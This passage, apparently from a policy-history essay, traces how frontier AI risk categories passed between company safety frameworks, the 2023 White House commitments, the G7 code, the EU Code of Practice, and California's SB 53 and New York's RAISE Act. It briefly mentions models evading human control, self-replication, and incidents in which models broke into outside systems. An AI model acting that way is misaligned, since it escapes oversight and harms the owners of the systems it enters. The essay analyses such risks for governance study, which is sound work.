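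Its endnotes suggest where each domain came from. For cyberattack, officials drew partly on the government's annual survey of security breaches. For biological weapons, they used a forthcoming report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues on whether language models widen access to dangerous biotechnology. For loss of control, they relied mainly on AI researchers, including Bostrom. They also adopted the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" within three months of the ARC Evals report, and cited that report's finding that current agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

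Officials also cited OpenAI's system card, research by Anthropic, and the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. They thanked a panel of eight expert reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the first of the two research papers, and Sara Hooker, who had co-written the second.

The British paper also reported that experts disagreed about how much AI adds to biological risk, and that studies had not yet shown whether a chatbot helps more than a web search. It called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and cited critics who think the subject distracts from present harms. The paper carries a notice that it is not government policy and that the reviewers only provided comments. It is evidence that officials knew of these ideas, and the objections to them, by October 2023.

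### Automated AI research

AI R&D is the best test of whether a risk category can pass from companies to governments, because security policy had no existing heading for it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had already argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The remaining question is when that idea first appeared on a list of risks.

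OpenAI said in its GPT-4 system card that it was plausible AI would speed up the development of better AI systems, but did not treat this as a separate risk. The card's section on "acceleration" is instead about the possibility that releasing GPT-4 might set off a race between developers and weaken safety standards.

| Date | Text | Treatment of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | "AI development", one of nine dangerous capabilities |
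| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | A tentative sign of a later, more dangerous class of model |
| October 2023 | UK Government discussion paper | A reason why AI progress may speed up, outside the risk headings |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Part of model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | A domain of its own |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's revised policy | One of two full capability thresholds |
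| 24 October 2024 | US National Security Memorandum on AI | An ability for government testers to assess |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | A tracked category of its own |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | One possible route to loss of control |

Companies were the first to put the domain in a policy, but British officials were writing about it only a month after Anthropic's first policy. They noted that automation could leave "less time to prepare for the associated risks", which is close to the argument companies make today. However, they placed the warning in a chapter on technical progress, and no government told anyone to test for the risk until the American memorandum a year later.

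That memorandum set a narrower test than the companies did. METR quotes its clause on models that could automate the "development and deployment of other models" with dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were worried that AI research as a whole could outpace oversight, even if no one set out to build a harmful model. The memorandum's clause is closer to the entry in Shevlane and colleagues' list on building new systems, "including AI systems with dangerous capabilities".

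Ten of that list's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and a year later the company became the first of the three developers to make machine-learning research a separate domain. This makes it hard to tell whether companies and governments drew on a common source or the domain originated in the companies. I lean towards the companies naming it first, because most of the list's authors were company staff and company policies adopted the idea before any government acted on it. But the companies were formalising an argument that outsiders had been making for decades.

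### Manipulation

Whether a company or a government named manipulation first depends on whether the term means propagandists using a text generator or products that exploit their own users. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its GPT-2 model, partly because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading text at scale. In April 2021 the European Commission's draft of the AI Act proposed to ban systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in harmful ways.

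The later record is just as mixed. By 2023 Google DeepMind was testing language models for manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. OpenAI listed persuasion in its first framework and dropped it from the tracked categories in 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published a code requiring companies to assess it. The company might have been complying with the code or acting on its own research. The dates fit both explanations, so the question of who named this domain first is best left undecided.

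### Why coming first does not prove influence

Publication dates are a poor guide to when people settled on an idea. Anthropic's revised policy and the American memorandum both gave AI R&D new prominence. The policy came out nine days before the memorandum, which is too short a time for one to have shaped the other. Biden's order had called for the memorandum a year earlier, so officials had probably been drafting it for months. They could have read the earlier OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks in that time, but we can't tell from the dates whether they did.

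People also discuss risks before publishing on them. Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants in two February 2023 events on dangerous capabilities, held a month before GPT-4's release. Anthropic was briefing officials by July 2023, two months before its first policy. Also in July, it joined the commitments that companies made at the White House, which named biosecurity and cybersecurity. Companies and officials could have influenced each other through such contacts. If an official told a company what worried the security services, the public record would not show it, and the company's document would still appear first.

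A shared source can produce the same pattern without either side influencing the other. Suppose Gryphon had advised one developer in February and a ministry in June. The developer's list would come out first and the ministry's would match it, although neither had looked at the other's. OpenAI noted a related problem in its system card, writing that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

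It is more useful to ask what the later body would have done without the earlier example. Governments would almost certainly have worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks without any company framework, because they already worried about cyberattacks and DARPA was already funding automated hacking. It is much less clear that American officials would have asked testers to look at automated AI research if researchers and companies had not named it first. The case for outside influence is therefore strongest in this domain, where governments had the least experience.

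Citations and shared wording are better evidence than dates. The British paper cites ARC Evals for autonomous replication, and Biden's order closely repeats a phrase from Anderljung and colleagues. ARC Evals was a non-profit with company partners, and a minority of the Anderljung group were company staff. Neither source is a company framework, and neither could have been, because Anthropic's first policy came out only weeks before both government texts and the other companies' policies came later.

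## Did voluntary commitments spread a single wording?

One list of AI risks spread almost word for word. Companies accepted it at the White House in July 2023, the G7 governments reused it in a code of conduct three months later, and EU legislators then put it into the preamble of the AI Act. The other commitments and declarations from these years mostly name similar risks in different words. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks but could choose which risks to cover.

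### The list of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of the eight was to have people inside and outside the company probe new models for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists five subjects to which this testing should give "significant attention":

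- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry" for making, acquiring or using weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of letting systems use tools and interact with other systems, including the ability to control physical equipment
- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
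- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than a company's best existing model, so they didn't cover any product then on the market.

### Why odd phrases matter more than shared topics

An unusual sentence shared by two texts is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared mention of cyberattack, which two drafters may well both name independently. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten drafters would name cyberattack unprompted, and that anyone copying an earlier list would certainly keep it. Finding cyberattack on both lists then multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). If one drafter in a thousand would write a particular odd sentence independently, and half of all copyists would keep it, finding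 that sentence in both texts multiplies the odds by 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001).

Shared mistakes are even better evidence of copying. Scholars use them to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from which, because two scribes rarely make the same arbitrary mistake independently.

Shared wording shows that two texts are related, but readers need the dates to tell which came first, and both may draw on an unpublished third text. Drafters may also borrow a convenient sentence about something that already worried them, so shared wording doesn't prove that the concern itself was borrowed.

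### From Washington to the G7 and Brussels

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the European Union also attends. Under Japan's chairmanship it began a series of talks on AI in May 2023, the Hiroshima process, and on 30 October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The EU's AI Act followed in June 2024. Its recital 110 describes the risks that the most capable general-purpose models could pose. (Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but create no duties by themselves.)

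| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Recital 110, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological; "lower barriers to entry" | Copied; adds nuclear weapons and "non-state actors" | Copied from the G7; drops "non-state actors" |
| Cyber | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", with a caveat about defensive uses | Copied, caveat included; adds "offensive" and changes "aid" to "enable" | Copied from the G7; drops the caveat |
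| Tool use | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Copied; adds interference with critical infrastructure | Copied from the G7 |
| Self-replication | Models that "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Copied; adds "or training other models" | Copied from the G7 |
| Societal risks | "bias and discrimination" | Copied; adds breaches of the law, including on privacy | Keeps bias and discrimination; drops breaches of the law |
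| Democracy and human rights | Absent | Added, with disinformation as an example | Copied from the G7 |
| Chain reactions | Absent | Added: an event that could affect "up to an entire city" | Copied from the G7 |

The July list contains a caveat that cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system. The G7 governments repeated all 21 words of this caveat unchanged, so they almost certainly copied it.

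The other detail is a comma in the White House list, which mentions weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code omits the comma after "design", leaving the meaningless pair "design acquisition", and recital 110 has the same error. The EU's drafters therefore almost certainly worked from the G7 text or something derived from it, not directly from the American one. They also introduced a grammatical error of their own by leaving out a "which" in the clause on cyber capabilities.

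The White House said in a fact sheet issued with the July commitments that it had consulted twenty countries about them, including Japan, and wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima process. The European Commission took part in the G7 talks, so the EU helped shape the code before EU legislators borrowed from it.

The G7 governments and the EU's legislators both edited the list but kept its structure, and its first five subjects appear in the same order in all three texts. The G7 governments added "or training other models", which brought in a narrow form of automated AI research a year before the American memorandum that instructed government testers to look for it. They also added disinformation and human rights, neither of which was among the five subjects in the American list. The EU's legislators removed the caveat about defensive uses, the clause most useful to a company that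 wants to sell a model with strong cyber skills.

Company frameworks mostly did not adopt the phrase about barriers to entry, which spread mainly from government to government. OpenAI's framework describes help to "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind's measures "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives an attacker.

### Who wrote the July list?

The White House published the finished commitments without naming their drafters or stating which side proposed each item, so the document doesn't show whether the five subjects came from the companies, from officials or from both. No later text in the chain shows this either.

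Government officials seem to have led the negotiations. Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May 2023. When the commitments came out eleven weeks later, the administration announced that it had "secured" them, and OpenAI said the White House had convened the process.

The wording is also consistent with a negotiation. Some clauses protect the companies, since the commitments cover only future models and the companies intend them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Officials presumably wanted the repeated references to national security and the statement that the commitments are meant to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The caveat about cyber defence could have come from either side, since security agencies also use such tools.

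The subjects, if not the wording, may have come from company practice. OpenAI's March 2023 account of GPT-4 had already discussed weapons, cybersecurity, self-replication, interactions with other systems, and bias. An official looking for tests that companies could actually run would have found all five there. However, OpenAI had also tested GPT-4 for nuclear risks, and the July list includes radiological risks but not nuclear ones, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

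So company practice seems somewhat more likely to be the origin of the five subjects, but who wrote the sentences is an open question. Their authorship affects how to read recital 110. European legislators put the industry's own description of its risks into the preamble of the law that regulates it if company staff wrote the list, but the legislators borrowed from another government if White House staff wrote it.

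### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his executive order on AI on the day the G7 published its code. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct. The order contained two lists of dangers, which seem to come from different sources.

One of the order's lists defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The wording of the third is close to that of Anderljung and colleagues. A model met the definition even if its developer had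 added safeguards against these uses. The definition leaves out the July commitments' items on tool use, self-replication and bias, so those commitments were probably not its main source.

The other list set out what companies had to report. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, developers of such models had to give the government the results of any tests on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are the first four subjects of the July list in the same order, with the weapons narrowed to biological ones and societal risks left out. A random order would match only one time in 24, but drafters tend to start with weapons, so the match is less striking than that figure suggests.

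The same White House produced the July list and the order within fifteen weeks, so some reuse is to be expected. The reuse shows that officials thought the list was good enough to turn a promise into a reporting duty on four of its five subjects. The order and the G7 code also both mention "non-state actors" in connection with weapons, which the July list does not. The term is standard in arms control, so this is only a hint that the same American officials worked on both the order and the code.

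### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days later, at the Bletchley summit, 28 countries including the United States and China endorsed a much vaguer list. In the Bletchley Declaration, they expressed particular concern about "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" and about the spread of disinformation. The declaration does not mention barriers to entry, tool use or self-replication, and it does not use the detailed wording that American officials had published that week. So many governments probably could not have agreed on a much more specific text.

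The Bletchley Declaration did contribute one phrase of its own, warning of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase reappears word for word in recital 110, just before the G7 list. The EU's legislators acknowledged the borrowing by introducing the whole passage as the risks that "international approaches have so far identified". But that wording makes the agreement sound broader than it was. Apart from the Bletchley phrase, nearly everything in the passage comes from the G7 code, and much of the code comes from the July commitments.

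At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text's summary of current good practice repeats the eight White House commitments in their original order: red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, outside reporting of flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on models, research on societal risks, and AI for great social challenges. Several are nearly verbatim, but the list of risks is gone. The companies' 2023 promise to red-team for concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas" became a promise to red-team for "severe and novel threats".

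The Seoul text added thresholds. Each company was to set out the level at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company took adequate precautions, explain how it chose that level, and say what it would do if a model reached it. Companies were to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The text does not specify which risks need a threshold.

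The few existing frameworks already worked this way. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit. The Seoul commitments, backed by two governments, brought the same kind of framework to more companies but did not specify which risks to cover. If nearly all later frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattack, the commitments cannot be the reason. The companies may have copied one another, taken advice from the same specialists, or simply shared the same worries.

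Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement in Seoul the next day that did name dangers. One was AI that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery", a phrase from arms-control treaties and the UN Security Council's 2004 resolution on such weapons. Another was AI that could evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term that ARC Evals had introduced the year before. The ministers thus took one item from diplomacy and another from a non-profit testing group, and neither from the July list.

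The same statement promised work on thresholds that governments would help define, with proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The statement from that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the companies' own remained the only ones in use under the voluntary system.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed a short accord with leaders of six companies: Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Elon Musk (xAI) and Greg Brockman (OpenAI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but their companies did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

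The accord consists mainly of four "layers" of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
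2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers.

None of the accord's layers gives the government a role. The accord has no thresholds, penalties or timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration did follow up with a later meeting between the signatories and the White House's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord added little in substance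 because the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord's list of risks is shorter than the 2023 list. It omits radiological weapons, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. It mentions tool use only in the clause about unintended access, which followed a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems.

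Forty-one days later, some of the same companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a longer list. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) was signed by nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Microsoft. The United States did not sign. The declaration covers misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" along with growing autonomy, misaligned models and loss of control, and it cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. A company's signature on a joint text is weak evidence of which risks it would have chosen alone, and the same may be true of a government's.

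Reporters have learned far more about how the accord was drafted than the 2023 document reveals about its own drafting. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Stan adds that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

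A company chief executive therefore wrote the first draft of what the president published as a White House accord. Its structure may partly reflect his company's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which required Facebook (now Meta) to set up an independent board committee and submit to an outside assessor. But boards and auditors are standard tools of corporate oversight, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

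The accord's wording for the three threats more likely came from the mandate of the American testing centre than from Meta's own framework, although the framework covered the same three. Since June 2025 the mandate had referred to "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the accord has the same words in the same order, except that "threats" replaces "weapons". Meta's framework paired chemical with biological risks, as most texts do. Four ordinary words in a row are much weaker evidence than the G7's missing comma, and they don't show whether Zuckerberg borrowed the phrase himself or officials added it to his draft.

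## How did the categories enter binding law?

Legislators have given the categories legal force by naming the risk domains in the law and by requiring each company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU, California and New York do both. They took the framework requirement from company practice, but most of the domains they name came from earlier government texts and expert panels.

If lawmakers name a risk domain in the law, a company cannot drop it by revising its own policy. But if they only require a safety framework, the company decides what to promise and the state enforces the promise, so whatever the companies agree on becomes the legal standard.

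| Text | Risks it names | What each company decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Its own risk tiers, and any further systemic risks it finds | Final since July 2025; companies may decline to sign, but the AI Act binds them anyway |
| California, SB 53 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Its own thresholds and safeguards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
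| New York, RAISE Act | As passed in June 2025: CBRN weapons and unsupervised crimes | Its own safety protocol | The governor signed it in December 2025, subject to amendments; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act defines systemic risk without naming a domain. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 gives examples but creates no duties, so the Code's drafters had to decide which risks every signatory must assess.

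The European Commission's AI Office ran the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the working group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance inside companies. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright.

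The first draft, from November 2024, had six headings: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had cut the list to the current four. They removed the separate heading for automated research and moved discrimination to a set of further risks for companies to consider.

Copying from the companies doesn't easily explain these cuts. The chairs dropped automated research, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind already treated as a separate domain. They kept manipulation, which METR found in only two of twelve company policies.

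In the final text, the CBRN entry includes models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for people seeking CBRN weapons. This was the fourth official text to use the White House's July 2023 phrase about lowering barriers to entry. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

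The Code's criteria for choosing risks look more like the industry's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists them as whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, develops quickly, cascades, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great harm. The Frontier Model Forum's tests for what belongs in a company framework are also based on new capabilities, scale, speed and irreversibility. Risk managers in other industries use similar criteria, though, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of borrowing.

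Civil society groups opposed the demotion of discrimination. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe argued that the change weakened the protection of fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the draft made assessing such risks voluntary. The final Code kept the four headings.

The companies' loudest public complaints were about matters other than the list of risks. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned about copyright rules, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access, so they may have argued about the list in private.

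The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance, but Meta, which did not sign, has to show it by other means.

### The Californian bill that failed

California's list began with Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and which never became law. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with published frameworks. An early version of the bill already listed CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits autonomously, according to a summary by California Senate Judiciary Committee staff.

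Three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Biden's October 2023 order had used the same computing figure and also named CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so it probably influenced the bill.

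An early version of the bill referred directly to company practice. Its definition of the safety guidance that developers should consult included "testing procedures undertaken by developers of comparable models". The Assembly committee deleted that definition in June 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposed much heavier duties than the later law. The version that passed barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The Senate had approved the bill by 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 15, as CalMatters (2024) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

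Newsom accepted that the dangers were real, and he wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

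Li had opposed the bill, so the group did not simply represent its advocates. Fortune (2024) quoted her warning that the bill "will harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller developers. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, had supported it.

### What the working group cited

The group took its risk categories from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that they built directly on it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the international report, and 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses and market concentration.

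The panel found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. It found growing but unclear evidence for widespread job losses and for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". SB 53 therefore covers the dangers for which the experts thought the evidence was weaker. Bommasani and colleagues made this uncertainty their main argument for laws that would generate more evidence.

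That wording reached the statute. Its findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Legislators kept the order of the risks but left out the labour market. Wiener had quoted the same phrase from the working group when he explained the bill in July 2025. The path from the international panel to the law's findings is therefore well documented.

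Companies supplied much of the newer evidence. To show that the risks had grown since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues cited these company findings:

- OpenAI had rated a model as a medium risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy.
- Anthropic had seen a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and had then released Claude Opus 4 with them.
- Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for cyberattack.

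They also cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The companies had chosen what to test, so they were bound to have the most evidence on the risks they already listed, and there would have been no test results to cite for an unlisted risk.

The legislature's staff used a similar mix of sources. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, relied on the international report for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it used the study by Soice and colleagues that British officials had cited in 2023, a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For loss of control, it relied on OpenAI's account of GPT-4, Anthropic's account of Claude 4 and outside experiments. It also described AI propaganda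 and persuasive chatbots at length, but the bill does not cover manipulation.

### How the definition changed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described it as adopting key elements of the working group's report. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk comes mainly from SB 1047, as its successive versions show.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
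|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for most entries, $500 million in damage | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| CBRN | Creating or using a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Unchanged from July |
| Cyberattack | An attack on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Conducting or assisting in an attack | An attack with no meaningful human oversight |
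| Other crimes | Acts with limited human oversight that would be crimes if a person committed them | Extortion, theft, or serious or violent felonies with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Evading the control of the developer or user | Unchanged from July |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Not listed | Not listed |

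The July column comes from the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That analysis and the September one both list SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as models for the new bill.

The cyberattack clause changed the most. The July wording would have covered a criminal gang that used a model to plan an attack on a hospital network, if the harm was large enough, but the enacted wording probably would not. The September analysis lists thirteen changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns, including "narrowing and refining various definitions", but does not identify who asked for the change to the cyber clause.

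SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A company therefore cannot dismiss its model's help with a weapon by arguing that a rival's model would have given the same help. Meta's framework left room for that defence because its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

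### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model causes or materially enables. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The wording of the crime clause, including its reference to "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", closely follows SB 1047, a Californian bill that had been vetoed.

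As passed, the RAISE Act was tougher than SB 53 on procedure. It gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York used it as one within three months.

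### Did lawmakers copy industry practice?

The case that the law copied company practice is strongest for the framework itself. California's legislators described published frameworks in their findings as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. The legislators made frameworks compulsory because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed.

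*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that legislation uses company frameworks "as a source and point of reference". It cites the EU Code and SB 53, which both require companies to have frameworks, but this does not show that lawmakers took their risk domains from the companies' frameworks.

The laws and the company frameworks don't list all the same risks. The laws have no separate category for automated AI research, which half of METR's twelve companies cover, but they include nuclear and radiological weapons, which many companies leave out. The two state laws also cover murder and theft by an unsupervised model, which has no obvious counterpart in the company frameworks. If lawmakers had copied the companies' lists, the laws would probably match them more closely.

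California also left out conditions for halting development or deployment, which most of METR's twelve policies include. The ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to address include thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors.

What the law enforces therefore depends on how much companies promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on set categories such as CBRN and cyberattack.

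Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can also encourage them to write vague ones. A company that says it "may consider" stopping training can hardly break that commitment, unlike one that promises to stop at a stated threshold. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring companies to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

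The EU Code relies less on what companies volunteer. Signatories choose their own tiers, but they must assess four named risks and look for others. This requirement partly fills the gap that Stelling and colleagues found.

### Did companies object to the domains or the duties?

Several developers fought these laws, but their published objections were nearly all about duties, costs and who should regulate. Their opposition therefore doesn't seem to count much against the idea that lawmakers were adopting the industry's own list.

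In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 required developers to certify a model as safe before training it, which it called a "perpetual catch-22". It also argued that the shutdown rule and liability for other people's uses would discourage companies from releasing open models. The committee removed the first problem and narrowed the second. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic received many of the changes it asked for and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

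The pattern was similar in 2025, when the Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that SB 53 should apply to risky models whatever the size of the developer. Extending the law to small developers would also have spread its burden to their members' competitors. The groups also wanted clearer rules for companies that modify someone else's model, better protection of trade secrets, no special whistleblower rules, lower penalties and 60 days to correct mistakes. They did not ask legislators to remove any risk domain.

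OpenAI suggested that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or an agreement with a federal testing body. The Code's list of risks is longer than California's, so OpenAI was evidently not trying to avoid the risk categories. The enacted law adopts a small part of this suggestion by allowing state officials to let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard.

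Most of the thirteen changes that legislators made for opponents also reduced duties. They dropped independent audits, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The main exception is the narrower cyber clause, which shows that bargaining can narrow what a domain covers while its name stays in the law.

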